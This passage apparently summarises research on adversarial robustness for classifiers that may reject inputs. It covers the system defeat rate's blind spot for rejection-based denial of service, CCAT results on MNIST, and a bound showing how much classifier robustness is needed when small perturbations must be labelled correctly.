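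The system defeat rate also does not penalize rejecting an attacked input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to take over. An attacker who wants to disrupt the service only has to trigger rejections. On MNIST, CCAT rejected 1.8% of clean digits, but for 99.3% of digits it rejected at least one version changed by no more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1.

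They therefore suggest that a system should have to label small perturbations correctly and be free to reject only larger ones. For two classes, they prove how much robustness this requires. Take any classifier and reject every input that lies too close to its decision boundary. If the budget is ε and the system has to label all changes up to $\alpha\varepsilon$, the best choice of rejection distance gives an error rate no higher than the original classifier's error at

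$$\varepsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the budget is 8/255. If the system may reject any changed input, α is 0 and the original classifier has to be robust only at 4/255, as in Tramèr's theorem. If the system has to label changes of up to 2/255, the classifier has to be robust at 5/255. If the system has to label everything within the budget, the classifier has to be robust at the full 8/255, and rejection gives no guaranteed benefit.
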